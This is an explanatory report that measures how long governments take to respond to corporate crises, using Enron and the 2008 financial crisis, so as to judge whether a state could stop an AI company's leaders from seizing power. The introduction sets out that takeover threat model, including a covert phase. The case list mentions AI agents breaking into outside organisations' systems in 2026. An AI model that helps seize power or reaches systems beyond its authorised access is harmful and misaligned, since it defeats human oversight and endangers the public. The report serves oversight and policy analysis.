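# How fast governments react to corporate crises, and whether they could stop an AI company from seizing power in time

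## How to measure the speed of a state's response

When a company fails or becomes dangerous, a government can lend it money, fine it, forbid part of its business or take it over. Some governments have acted overnight, while others have spent years on a problem that people had described to them in writing. Delay usually costs money and sometimes leads to deaths. Advanced AI adds another risk. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that a handful of people at the head of an AI company might one day use its systems to seize control of a state. If such an attempt took only days or weeks, a state that took months or years to respond to past corporate crises might act too late.

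### Four dates and three lags

The answer depends on where the time goes, and four dates are enough to show that.

| Date | What marks it | Lag that ends on it |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | The earliest specific sign of the problem that was public, or had reached an official, at the time | None: the clock starts here |
| Recognition | A responsible authority starts to treat the matter as serious, for instance by opening a formal investigation | Recognition lag |
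| Decision | The authority issues an order, a law or an offer of money | Decision lag |
| Effect | The company's conduct or condition changes | Execution lag |

A first order sometimes fails. The execution lag then runs on until the company's conduct does change, however many further orders that takes.

The scheme comes from economic policy. The economist Milton Friedman (1948), in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, wanted to know whether governments that try to smooth out booms and slumps might make them worse. Friedman split the delay into the time from the need for action to the recognition of that need, the time from recognition to action, and the time from action to its effects. If the total is long and unpredictable, help for a slump may arrive when the recovery is already under way. The lags also trade off against each other. A central bank can buy securities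 very promptly but then waits longest for results, whereas a change in public spending takes longest to arrange and affects employment almost at once. (Friedman admitted that much of this was conjecture.)

Friedman proposed making the response automatic. When incomes fall, tax receipts drop and unemployment payments rise without anyone having to notice the slump. This removes the first lag, and good administration can cut the second to almost nothing. Friedman thought legal reform could do little about the third.

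Friedman starts measuring when action is needed, which is earlier than the first warning. In a fraud, the need arises on the day someone falsifies the accounts, when no official can know of it. Measuring from the first warning is fairer to officials, and the starting date is much easier to establish, but it leaves out the time when the problem is hidden. In a seizure of power, this is the covert phase, before outsiders can see what is happening, and it could be most of the attempt.

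In an invented example, an auditor writes to a financial regulator on 1 March that a payments company cannot account for a fifth of its customers' money. A junior team holds the letter until 20 May, when the regulator opens a formal investigation. The regulator orders the company to stop taking deposits on 4 June, and the company complies on 9 June. The recognition lag is 80 days, the decision lag 15 and the execution lag 5, a total of 100 days.

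Whether 100 days is slow depends on the harm. Write *R*, *D* and *E* for the three lags, and *H* for the time from the first warning until the harm becomes irreversible. The state acts in time only if

*R* + *D* + *E* < *H*.

A 100-day response is fast enough if the company's owners need a year to move the money abroad. If they need only 14 days, the response comes 86 days too late, and it would still have come 71 days too late if the state had decided instantly on 20 May. An automatic rule like Friedman's would do better. If the law required any payments company to stop taking deposits once its records fell 5% short of its customers' balances, *R* and *D* would shrink to almost nothing, and the five days of execution would fit within the 14. Such a rule relies on a trigger, which is an event or measured threshold that prompts or obliges an authority to act. The rule works only if somebody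 can measure the threshold, and a company can defeat it by falsifying its records.

It also matters whether the state is rescuing a firm or restraining it. A rescue protects a firm or its creditors from loss, usually with the firm's consent, so the firm has reason to hurry. A restraint stops, limits or takes over a firm against its will, so the firm may use its lawyers to delay it. People using a company to seize power would have to be restrained, so a rescue that officials complete over a weekend is weaker evidence than it first appears that the state could stop them quickly.

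### What an authority needs before it acts

A regulator is a public body with the legal power to make or enforce rules for an industry. It can typically fine a company, order it to change its conduct or withdraw its licence. For example, one regulator certifies aircraft, and another polices what companies tell their investors. Most regulators learn of trouble from a company's own filings, from complaints or from newspapers, because they do not watch any single company day by day.

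Bank failures are a good test of whether early knowledge leads to early action, because supervisors watch banks closely and see a good deal that the public does not. No set of rules can anticipate every risk, and *About Bank Supervision*, from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, describes supervision as an attempt to fill that gap by assessing how well each bank manages its risks. The Federal Reserve shares this work with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and state agencies. Examiners do not run banks, as the San Francisco Fed, one of the central bank's regional arms, points out, but they require a bank to correct weaknesses in its finances or risk management. Under operating principles that the central bank updated in September 2026, examiners should concentrate on significant threats and take "timely, proportionate action", according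 to the Federal Reserve's *Vice Chair for Supervision Speeches and Testimonies*.

An injunction is a court order that requires someone to do something or to stop doing it. Anyone who disobeys is in contempt of court, which a judge can punish with fines or jail. A court can act only after somebody brings a case. In US federal courts, a judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, even before hearing the other side, if the applicant shows that immediate and irreparable harm is coming. Such an order lapses after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to more time. A preliminary injunction can last until the end of a trial, but the other side must get notice first, and the applicant must show, among other things, that it is likely to win. Courts may well be the quickest part of the state to respond once someone brings evidence and a legal claim.

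Regulators can rarely act on suspicion alone. They need evidence, because the company can challenge an order and US judges set aside agency decisions that they find arbitrary. They also need a statute that allows this order to this kind of company. Without one, they can do little more than send a stern letter or request new legislation, however alarming the evidence. The investigators who find a problem seldom have the power to sign the order, so a senior official must agree or a board of commissioners must vote. The company often has a say as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Bank Regulation* explains that bank regulators frequently settle disputes over an examination by informal discussion, and that a bank can appeal against the results. These steps protect companies from mistaken or spiteful decisions, but they take time. Most of that time falls in the decision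 lag, though staff who hold back a suspicion until they have better proof lengthen the recognition lag instead.

Some of the delay has less to do with procedure than with inertia and politics. In a 1961 article excerpted by AIER, an American economics institute, Friedman argued that these lengthen the time between recognition and action by making officials slow to reverse a policy that has gone wrong. A regulator that has already approved a product or a company is in much the same position.

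### Signs that look like warnings only afterwards

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured it on a question similar to this report's, whether a public authority should have taken a precaution. They gave 76 Stanford undergraduates evidence about a new drawbridge in Duluth. A winter operator, who could raise the bridge if ice or debris piled up beneath it, would cost the city $100,000 a year. A flood would cost $1 million. The operator was therefore worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%.

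One group of students had to decide before any flood, and 24% chose to hire. The other students heard almost the same testimony presented as a trial after a flood, and 57% held the city liable for not hiring. The judge also warned about half of the trial group about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes, but this made practically no difference: 56% of them held the city liable, against 58% of those who weren't warned. Students are not regulators, and a trial invites blame more than a planning meeting does. But the trial groups also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood, which is hard to explain by the courtroom setting alone.

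Later experiments are less consistent. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants put the actual outcome at about 61% likely under hindsight instructions and 50% under foresight instructions. Those who started with hindsight instructions lowered their estimate from 59% to 49% when the instructions changed, so people can apparently set an outcome aside when the task requires it. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports the reverse of the usual bias, with participants rating outcomes as less foreseeable once they had happened. Their memory of what they had expected still shifted towards the outcome. That shift matters for timing a government's response, because it makes an official's recollection two years later much weaker evidence than a dated letter.

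The problem also occurs outside laboratories. Many writers on the 1994 genocide in Rwanda argue that governments had plenty of early, high-quality warnings. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias*, examined the sources behind this view and found that most contained no actual warning. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, had already urged researchers to distinguish signs and indications from actual warnings.

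A first warning therefore counts only if it is a document or broadcast from the time that identifies the company and the fault that later did the damage, and if it was public or in an official's hands. In the invented example, the January newspaper column about payments companies growing too fast does not count, because it identifies neither the company nor the fault. The February memo identifies both, but it does not count either, because it circulates only inside the company. The auditor's letter counts. For Meyer and colleagues, a persuasive warning must also make clear why the matter is relevant and what action it calls for. By that standard, some first warnings would fall later, and the recognition lags would look shorter. Warnings also differ in strength, and Ikani's *Beyond the Binary* places the success of a warning process on a spectrum from full success to complete failure.

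A warning can also reach an official without reaching the right one. Before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, but the information was scattered across several agencies and bureaucracy delayed some of it, as Wohlstetter showed in *Pearl Harbor* (1962). The recognition lag includes such delays because it runs until an authority responsible for the matter takes it seriously.

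A long delay does not prove that officials made a mistake. Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, uses the term under-reaction only for a failure to act early or decisively enough given the knowledge and means available at the time. That seems the right standard for judging officials, but when the question is whether a state would act too late, an excusable delay matters as much as an inexcusable one.

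### The crises that never happened

Corporate crises usually become famous because the state did not prevent them, so a sample of famous crises will overstate how slowly states respond. Suppose that 100 companies get into serious trouble. Supervisors quietly deal with 90 of them in a month each, and the other 10 become scandals after three years of delay. The average delay is (90 × 1 + 10 × 36) / 100, or 4.5 months. A historian who knows only about the scandals will report an average of 36 months.

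The 90 are hard to find because US bank supervisors keep examination findings confidential and nobody holds a public inquiry into a collapse that did not happen. False alarms, in which the same signs appeared and nothing followed, are also missing. Meyer selected cases partly for their news coverage, and conceded that hidden or forgotten failures may well exist. According to Meyer, foreign policy research concentrates on states that did too little, although nobody knows whether that mistake is more common than doing too much.

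Over-reaction can also be expensive. When the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in April 2010, European aviation authorities closed northern airspace, following long-standing guidance to avoid volcanic ash at any concentration. Daily flights fell by more than 80% in three days. The closure disrupted travel for 10 million passengers and cost the industry over $1.7 billion. The authorities then changed how they measured the ash and let flights resume gradually. Meyer classes the closure as an over-reaction. The guidance worked much like one of Friedman's automatic rules, in that it produced a very fast response but was designed for a different situation.

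Eight well-known cases therefore cannot give an average speed for governments. They can show which lag took up the time in each case, and the fastest show what a determined state can do. Enron is included because it runs from early doubts to a new law, the 2008 financial crisis because rescues took days while restraints took years, and the Boeing 737 MAX because the regulator relied on the company it oversaw. China stopped both Ant Group and Didi within days, so including them partly corrects the bias towards slow states. TikTok is included as a forced sale that took more than five years, FTX as a company that no single US regulator supervised, and Silicon Valley Bank as one whose supervisors recorded findings for years before a two-day run. The AI agent break-ins of 2026, in which AI models working through software tools got into outside organisations' systems, are the only case about frontier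 AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models.

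## Enron: from the first warnings to the law of 2002

Enron started out in natural gas pipelines and grew into the largest trader of gas and electricity in the United States. On 2 December 2001, it became the largest American company to have filed for bankruptcy. Thousands of employees lost their jobs and much of their retirement savings. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell their investors, had opened its first inquiry into Enron's accounting less than four months before the bankruptcy. *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a staff report of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, reconstructs what the SEC and the private firms around Enron knew, and when.

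### How Enron counted future profits and hid debt

Under mark-to-market accounting, a company records a contract at its current value and revalues it every quarter. For Enron, this meant booking all the profit it expected from a contract on the day it signed. Take an invented ten-year contract that should earn $10 million a year. Traditional accounting would show $10 million of profit each year. If future money is discounted at 5% a year, mark-to-market accounting would show

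10/1.05 + 10/1.05² + … + 10/1.05¹⁰ ≈ $77 million

in the first year and very little after that. Enron therefore had to keep signing more contracts to show rising profits, as a writer in *Forbes* pointed out in 1993.

A second weakness was that Enron had to rely on its own models to estimate the value of long or complicated contracts, because an exchange quotes prices only for gas delivered in the next few months. If Enron assumed $12 million a year in the example, the first year's profit would rise to $93 million without any change in the contract. In 2000, gains that Enron had not yet received in cash made up more than half of its $1.41 billion pre-tax profit.

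Much of the debt sat in special purpose entities, which are companies created for one limited purpose, such as holding an asset. Enron could leave an entity's debts off its own balance sheet if an independent investor supplied at least 3% of the capital and controlled the entity. Some of its entities failed this test. Enron also traded with partnerships run by its own chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. In one deal, it apparently sold fibre-optic capacity worth $33 million to such a partnership for $100 million and booked a $67 million gain. The partnership accepted the price because Enron had promised to cover its losses, so Enron still carried the risk of an asset it claimed to have sold.

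### From the first doubts to the bankruptcy

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 September 2000 | Jonathan Weil reports in the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* that Enron would have lost money in the second quarter without unrealised gains |
| 5 March 2001 | Bethany McLean asks in *Fortune* whether Enron is overpriced, and calls its accounts nearly impenetrable |
| 2 April 2001 | Enron files its annual report for 2000, with an obscure footnote on deals with a "related party" |
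| 6 May 2001 | Off Wall Street, a research firm, tells clients to sell and values the shares at about half their price |
| 14 August 2001 | Jeffrey Skilling resigns as chief executive |
| August 2001 | Sherron Watkins, a vice-president, warns the chairman, Kenneth Lay, of improper accounting; the SEC's Fort Worth office opens an informal inquiry |
| 16–17 October 2001 | Enron announces a $1 billion charge against earnings; the *Wall Street Journal* reports on Fastow's partnerships |
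| 22 October 2001 | Enron discloses that the SEC is investigating |
| 31 October 2001 | Enron announces that the investigation is now formal, which allows SEC staff to issue subpoenas |
| 8 November 2001 | Enron says it will correct more than four years of accounts |
| 28 November 2001 | Rating agencies cut Enron's debt to junk, and a rescue merger with a rival, Dynegy, collapses |
| 2 December 2001 | Enron files for bankruptcy |
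| 30 July 2002 | President George W. Bush signs the Sarbanes-Oxley Act |

Weil's article is the first warning because it was public and identified both the company and one of the faults that later damaged it. Watkins's memo does not count because it stayed inside Enron. Another insider, Margaret Ceconi, came closer when she emailed the SEC in July 2001 to ask whether a company could move losses from one subsidiary to another. An SEC employee phoned back, but Ceconi did not name Enron until the investigation was public.

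The recognition lag was 406 days if recognition means the formal investigation. It was at least 328 days if recognition means the informal inquiry, which followed Skilling's resignation and was partly prompted by it. The SEC issued no order that stopped or changed anything at Enron before the bankruptcy. The first decision of the kind this report counts was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 272 days after the formal investigation became public. Enron had already failed by then, so there is no execution lag to measure.

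The harm took 438 days, from Weil's article to the bankruptcy, and on the stricter count recognition alone took all but 32 of them. Using the bankruptcy as the end point favors the government, because many shareholders had lost most of their money well before then. The shares fell from $84 in early January 2001 to about $25 by the end of September. The result also depends on which warning counts as the first. Weil wrote about estimated profits, not the partnerships. If the first warning had to be about the partnerships, the count might start as late as 17 October 2001, when the SEC was already looking into Enron and only 46 days remained before the bankruptcy.

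### Permissions that nobody checked

The SEC knew about the weakness in mark-to-market accounting before Enron adopted it. In June 1991, Enron told the SEC that it wanted to use the method, which was unusual outside the financial industry, for a new gas-trading subsidiary. SEC staff questioned the company for months. They suggested that Enron publish the new figures alongside the traditional ones until it was clear how reliable the new ones were, but Enron resisted.

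On 30 January 1992, the SEC's chief accountant agreed not to object to Enron's use of mark-to-market accounting from its 1992 accounts onwards, on the understanding that Enron would value its contracts with market prices or other objective data. Twelve days later, Enron replied that it would start with its 1991 accounts instead. The SEC apparently never answered. It also had no procedure for checking whether Enron used such data, and left that to Enron's auditor.

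The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 limited what other businesses the owner of a gas or electricity utility could run. Six times in ten years, Enron or a subsidiary successfully claimed an exemption or obtained a staff decision that kept it outside the Act. In March 1997, the SEC also exempted Enron from the Investment Company Act of 1940, which regulates businesses that mainly invest in securities. Enron needed this exemption because it held minority stakes in power plants and pipelines abroad. One condition was that Enron not present itself as a business that traded securities. SEC staff did not check whether the exemption still made sense as Enron turned from an energy company into a trading company.

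The Senate committee's staff thought that these decisions were defensible when the SEC made them, and that Enron would probably have reorganised itself to escape the two Acts anyway. They criticised the SEC for not following up. In the accounting case especially, the SEC had identified the right danger and set the right condition, and a routine check on how Enron valued its contracts might have led it to recognise the problem years earlier.

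### Watchdogs that relied on one another

When Congress wrote the Securities Act of 1933, it considered having government auditors inspect companies' books but left the job to private accountants. The SEC therefore relies on a company's auditor to test the figures and on the company's board to supervise the managers. An auditor that finds fraud must tell the board, and then the SEC if the board does not deal with it.

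Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, told the board that some of the transactions were "high-risk accounting", and in February 2001 its partners discussed among themselves how aggressive Enron was. But Andersen had helped design many of the transactions, and in 2000 it earned $27 million from Enron for consulting and $25 million for the audit. The board met about five times a year and spent less than an hour on even the most complicated deals. Its members received about $350,000 each in 2000, more than twice the national average.

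Investors could also consult rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. The law let companies give these agencies information in private that they could not give to other analysts in the same way. Yet Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch rated Enron's debt as investment grade, the category for safe borrowers, until four days before the bankruptcy. In the last weeks, they were waiting for the Dynegy merger. The analysts at Standard & Poor's told the Senate staff that they did not read Enron's proxy statements, the documents sent to shareholders before a vote, although one of these named Fastow as the officer behind the partnerships. At least eight federal statutes and 47 federal regulations used the agencies' ratings as a benchmark, so the legal consequences of losing investment grade could not take effect while the agencies waited.

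Wall Street's stock analysts did no better. All 15 the Senate staff studied rated Enron a "buy" or "strong buy" on 17 October 2001, the day of the *Journal*'s story. Ten still did on 8 November, when Enron admitted that years of its accounts were wrong. Many worked for banks that earned large fees from Enron.

This arrangement lengthened the recognition lag because each watchdog took the silence of the others as reassurance. On 19 October, Curt Launer of the bank Credit Suisse First Boston told clients that Enron's board, auditors and lawyers had properly scrutinised the partnerships. But the board had relied on the managers, and the rating agencies had largely accepted what Enron's officials told them, so these seemingly independent checks depended in large part on Enron's own word. The SEC had reason to distrust the system by then. Companies had corrected their past accounts 270 times in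 2001, up from three in 1981, and in 1998 its chairman, Arthur Levitt, had publicly complained about auditors and analysts who went along with manipulated earnings.

### Too few staff, and a fraud built to pass review

The SEC did not review Enron's annual reports for 1998, 1999 or 2000, which was understandable given its workload. The division that reads company filings had about 330 people for more than 17,000 public companies, and it gave priority to firms selling shares for the first time, whose numbers peaked in 2000. In the 2001 fiscal year, it completed a full or financial review of only 16% of annual reports. It aimed to review each company every three years, and Enron's last review had ended in February 1999, so the next was not due until 2002. In August 2001, the division noticed the bad press about Enron and marked the company's next annual report for attention. Enron never filed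 that report, which was due on 1 April 2002.

A shortage of staff explains only part of the SEC's failure, though more staff would certainly have helped. In February 2001, Enron asked the SEC to assign its filings to a different group of reviewers, because it was no longer mainly a pipeline company. The SEC moved it to the group for financial firms, and nobody there reviewed the filings. The SEC could also have replied to Enron's letter of February 1992 with little or no extra money.

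The other defence is that a review could not have found the fraud. One SEC employee described the process as a "desk audit", in which staff check whether a company has explained its accounting clearly but do not generally test whether the numbers are true. When the SEC reviewed Enron's 1997 accounts, which the company later had to correct, its 15 comments barely touched on the fraud. An accounting professor who read the same filing for the committee called it murky but found no sign of fraud on its face.

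This is persuasive for 1997 but much less so for 2000. Enron's annual report for 2000 listed more than 50 pages of affiliates and included the notorious footnote 16, seven paragraphs on transactions with an unnamed related party. Everyone the Senate staff consulted, including people at the SEC, agreed that such dealings generally deserve further inquiry. They said so after the collapse, so hindsight may have influenced them. But TIAA-CREF, a large pension investor, had kept the company out of its actively managed portfolio as early as 1998 because of Enron's off-balance-sheet entities. Even if the filings could not prove fraud, they could raise enough suspicion for the SEC to start asking questions.

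A review of the 2000 report would still have come late, because Enron filed it only eight months before the bankruptcy. The Senate staff conceded that an ordinary review could probably have done little more than hasten the collapse. An earlier collapse would have spared people who bought shares in the meantime. Preventing the wider damage would have required regular reviews from the late 1990s, and probably some real auditing.

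### What the energy regulator knew

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale trade in electricity and gas, began examining Enron before the SEC did. In May 2001, its general counsel asked staff to study Enron Online, the website on which Enron traded. The staff saw that the trading business depended on Enron's financial health and considered whether the company might fail. In their report of 16 August, two days after Skilling resigned, they called failure a remote possibility.

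According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Committee Staff Investigation of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Oversight of Enron* (2002), the report gave little support for that conclusion, and none of FERC's commissioners received it before the collapse. Afterwards, FERC set up no formal process to monitor Enron's finances. By November, its officials were worried enough to contact the Federal Reserve and the White House about the effect on energy markets.

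FERC had also held evidence of a suspicious transaction since 1997. Certain wind farms could charge higher prices only if no utility, or owner of a utility, held more than half of them. Enron was buying a utility in Oregon, so it sold a half share in three wind farms to an entity called RADR. In the applications to FERC, Enron disclosed that it would lend RADR all the purchase money, protect RADR's owners from certain tax bills and keep an option to buy the stakes back. FERC usually had engineers review such applications, without anyone with financial expertise, and it approved all three within seven weeks. Prosecutors later alleged that the sales let Enron secretly keep control of the wind farms, and that Fastow and a deputy were behind RADR.

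When Enron bought the stakes back in 2000, it kept the higher prices by applying to the SEC for another exemption. FERC treated a good-faith application as sufficient unless the SEC rejected it. The SEC had still not ruled more than two years later, and each agency told the Senate staff that judging Enron's good faith was the other's job. FERC did not read the notices that Enron filed about the repurchases. A FERC employee said the agency did nothing with such notices except "put a number on a piece of paper".

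FERC also responded slowly to California's electricity crisis. Its staff suggested in November 2000 that it investigate whether individual companies were manipulating the market. FERC ordered such an investigation 15 months later, in February 2002, and the former head of Enron's western trading desk pleaded guilty to conspiracy that October.

The memorandum on FERC deserves some caution, because it came from the committee's Democratic staff and the Republican minority published its own views in *FERC and its Oversight of Enron Corp*. In *Testimony of Pat Wood, III* (2002), Wood told the committee that FERC had moved aggressively to apply the lessons since he became chairman in September 2001. This defends the new leadership but does not explain the wind farm approvals or the August report.

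### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act almost eight months after Enron's bankruptcy. By then, several other large companies had also been accused of fraud, and the bankruptcy of the telecommunications company WorldCom in July 2002 had surpassed Enron's as the largest in American history. These later scandals may well have shortened the decision lag.

The Act created an independent board to set standards for auditors, inspect their work and punish them. It barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It also created a new federal crime of securities fraud and let the SEC ban people who had committed securities fraud from company boards without going to court.

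Part of the 2002 law had been proposed before the first warning about Enron. In June 2000, the SEC proposed to stop auditors from doing much of their consulting work for the companies they audited. The accounting profession and members of Congress objected, and the final rule of November 2000 mainly required companies to disclose the fees they paid their auditors. Congress adopted much of the original proposal two years later, after Enron's collapse had strengthened the case for it.

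The Act also authorised more money for the SEC, although Congress had not yet provided it by October 2002. It requires the SEC to review every public company's filings at least once every three years. If that rule had been in force in 1999, the SEC could have complied and still not reviewed Enron's filings until February 2002, two months after the bankruptcy.

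## The 2008 financial crisis: rescues in days, restraints in years

In the early 2000s, American lenders made more and more subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records. They sold many of these loans to investment banks, which bundled them into securities for investors around the world. When house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, firms that had bought such securities with borrowed money ran short of cash. By September 2008, several of the largest were failing at once. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, reported in 2011 that about four million American families had lost their homes.

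In 2008, the Federal Reserve repeatedly lent tens of billions of dollars to a failing firm within days. The Fed had taken years to restrict the lending that caused the losses, although it already had the legal power to do so.

### Early warnings about mortgages

The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 allowed the Federal Reserve to ban unfair or deceptive mortgage lending, even by companies that were not banks. In May 2000, Federal Reserve governor Edward Gramlich testified to Congress about such lending (Gramlich, 2000, *Predatory Lending Practices*). The next month, a joint report by the Treasury and the federal housing department (HUD) described loans to people who could not repay them and listed steps that the Federal Reserve should take.

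After the Federal Reserve held hearings, its staff drafted a rule that would in effect have barred lenders from granting any mortgage based only on the value of the house. According to *Credit Expansion*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, senior officials rejected the draft and adopted a much narrower rule in December 2001. Lenders changed their loan terms to avoid the rule, and it ended up covering very few subprime mortgages.

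These warnings were about harm to borrowers, and treating them as predictions of a banking crisis would be hindsight. A better candidate for the first warning is the 7 October 2004 testimony of Swecker (2004), an assistant director of the FBI, to a House subcommittee. Swecker said that if mortgage fraud became systemic, it would endanger financial institutions and hurt the stock market. Swecker named no single company, but the fault in this crisis lay in the practices of a whole industry.

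According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *All In*, Swecker asked for more money to investigate mortgage fraud, but officials at the FBI, the Justice Department or the White House budget office cut the requests. The FBI had 2,342 agent positions for white-collar crime in the 2004 fiscal year, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization Efforts* (2005). It later reduced that number to concentrate on terrorism. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that banks' reports of suspected mortgage fraud had grown 20-fold between 1996 and 2005. Those reports understated the problem, because many subprime lenders were not banks and did not have to file them.

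Government economists also disagreed about the danger. In March 2005, Richard Brown, chief economist of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, wrote that the housing boom could end in a "systemic bust". That June, the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee heard five presentations on housing and mortgages. Most members concluded that the chance of damage to financial institutions was moderate.

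The Federal Reserve held more hearings in 2006 and 2007, proposed a new rule in December 2007 and approved it on 14 July 2008. The rule prohibited lenders from disregarding a borrower's ability to repay when making loans in a category that included nearly all subprime loans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Highlights of Final Rule Amending Home Mortgage Provisions of Regulation Z* (2008). The staff had suggested something close to this before December 2001. When the rule was approved, the subprime market had been shut for a year. Most of the rule took effect only on 1 October 2009, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *News from Washington*.

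The Federal Reserve's decision came 1,376 days after Swecker's testimony, and lenders had another 444 days before they had to comply. At Enron, nearly all the delay came before the SEC recognised the problem, whereas the Federal Reserve's staff recognised the bad lending early enough to draft a remedy, and the Fed then spent most of the time deciding whether to use it.

It is less certain that an earlier rule would have prevented the crisis. Sheila Bair, who ran the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, thought a general requirement to document borrowers' income might have done so, and the commission's majority called the Federal Reserve's inaction a "pivotal failure". Three dissenting commissioners, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, listed ten essential causes, including a credit bubble they linked to global capital flows. House prices also fell steeply in Britain, Ireland and Spain, where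 the Federal Reserve did not set lending rules. An earlier rule would probably have prevented many of the worst American loans, but not a housing slump.

### The rescues and the new laws

The table measures each decision from the event that put it on officials' desks.

| Measure | Starting event | Decision | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns loan | 10 March 2008: Moody's downgrades mortgage securities that the firm had sold | 14 March 2008 | 4 |
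| Takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 30 July 2008: a new law creates a stronger regulator | 6 September 2008 | 38 |
| AIG loan | 15 September 2008: rating agencies downgrade AIG | 16 September 2008 | 1 |
| Bank rescue law | 20 September 2008: the Treasury sends Congress a draft | 3 October 2008 | 13 |
| Capital injections into banks | 3 October 2008: the rescue law provides the money | 14 October 2008 | 11 |
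| Mortgage lending rule | 7 October 2004: Swecker's testimony | 14 July 2008 | 1,376 |
| Dodd-Frank Act | 15 September 2008: Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy | 21 July 2010 | 674 |
| Volcker rule | 21 July 2010: the Dodd-Frank Act requires it | 10 December 2013 | 1,238 |

Bear Stearns was the fifth-largest American securities firm and had borrowed more than $30 for every dollar of its own. After the downgrade, clients and trading partners withdrew their money, and the firm used up nearly all its cash in four days. According to a staff report by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), the Federal Reserve lent to Bear Stearns through the bank JPMorgan Chase on Friday 14 March. Over the weekend, JPMorgan agreed to buy the firm, and the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $29 billion against a pool of Bear Stearns' mortgage assets, with JPMorgan taking the first $1 billion of any loss.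 On Sunday, the Federal Reserve also opened a new lending programme for other large securities firms.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were private companies with a public mission to buy or guarantee home mortgages so that lenders could make more of them. On 6 September, their new regulator put them into conservatorship, a form of state control meant to keep a company running. The next day, the Treasury promised to invest up to $100 billion in each. On 16 September, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG, which had sold other firms protection against losses on mortgage securities and could not meet those firms' demands for cash.

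Congress took slightly longer. On 29 September, the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue bill by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones share index fell by 778 points. The House passed an amended version four days later. The Treasury had asked for the money to buy bad mortgage assets, but it first bought shares in banks, which was quicker. On 13 October, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson summoned the heads of nine large banks, and all of them accepted the investment that day, although the chairman of Wells Fargo objected. The Treasury made the first payments on 28 October.

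The Dodd-Frank Act tightened supervision of large financial firms, moved consumer protection to a new agency and created a receivership power for failing firms that were not banks. It also required regulators to write the Volcker rule, which stops banks from trading for their own profit. Five agencies had to agree on how to distinguish such trading from trading on behalf of customers. Banks then had until July 2015 to comply with most of the rule.

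The rescues would look slower if the table measured every response from the first warning. Two Bear Stearns hedge funds that had invested heavily in mortgage securities collapsed in June 2007. Federal Reserve officials discussed the collapse but thought the funds "relatively unique", as the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission noted. Counting from that June, the rescue of Bear Stearns took nine months. A rule for an entire industry also naturally takes longer than a decision about one firm.

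A restraint on a single firm is a fairer comparison. In 2001, the New York Fed began investigating how CitiFinancial, a subsidiary of the bank Citigroup, treated its borrowers. The Federal Reserve fined the company $70 million in 2004. The process took about three years, even though it involved only one firm and the regulator already had the power to punish it. Even after the Federal Reserve had plainly recognised the problem in the mortgage market, its mortgage rule took seven months to go from formal proposal to final vote. Different starting dates therefore explain only part of the gap in speed between rescues and restraints.

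### Why the rescues were faster

The most obvious difference is that the rescued firms consented. AIG's directors gave up most of the company in one evening because the alternative was bankruptcy. CitiFinancial had no such reason to cooperate, and it was fined partly for impeding the investigation. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had not asked to be taken over, but their boards accepted within about a day of hearing the plan. Officials had leverage because the rescued firms needed government money. A company with plenty of cash, or one whose leaders expected to control the government soon, would not have that need.

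The Federal Reserve could also act without new legislation, because a 1991 amendment let it make emergency loans against almost any collateral, meaning assets that a borrower pledges against a loan. It used this power for both Bear Stearns and AIG. Goldman Sachs and other Wall Street firms had asked Congress to make it easier for the Fed to lend to them in an emergency after the securities firm Drexel Burnham Lambert failed in 1990.

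The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was much weaker. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008*, the regulator could legally put them into conservatorship but had no money to run them. Its director, James Lockhart, had sought stronger powers since taking office in May 2006. Congress granted them only in July 2008, and the regulator took over both companies 38 days later.

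Legal authority seems to speed up action that officials already want to take. The Federal Reserve had been able to restrict mortgage lending since 1994, but having that power did not make its officials want to use it. Officials can sometimes get results without legal authority. In September 1998, the Federal Reserve persuaded fourteen banks and securities firms to put $3.6 billion of their own money into Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund close to collapse. The Federal Reserve itself lent the fund nothing. But the firms had good reason to agree, because they stood to lose heavily if the fund failed.

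Deadlines forced officials to make decisions. Bear Stearns would have run out of cash on a particular day, but bad mortgages accumulated gradually, so no single day was the last chance to act. The months before the government took over Fannie Mae show how officials behaved without a deadline. In early March 2008, a White House economist sent the Treasury an analysis claiming that Fannie Mae was already insolvent and was hiding it through fraudulent accounting. Later that month, the regulator let Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac hold less capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, in return for a vague promise to raise more. Fannie Mae's chief executive had described the negotiations to a colleague as "a time game". Lockhart called an early version of the deal "perverse" but approved it almost unchanged, and Freddie Mac never raised the money.

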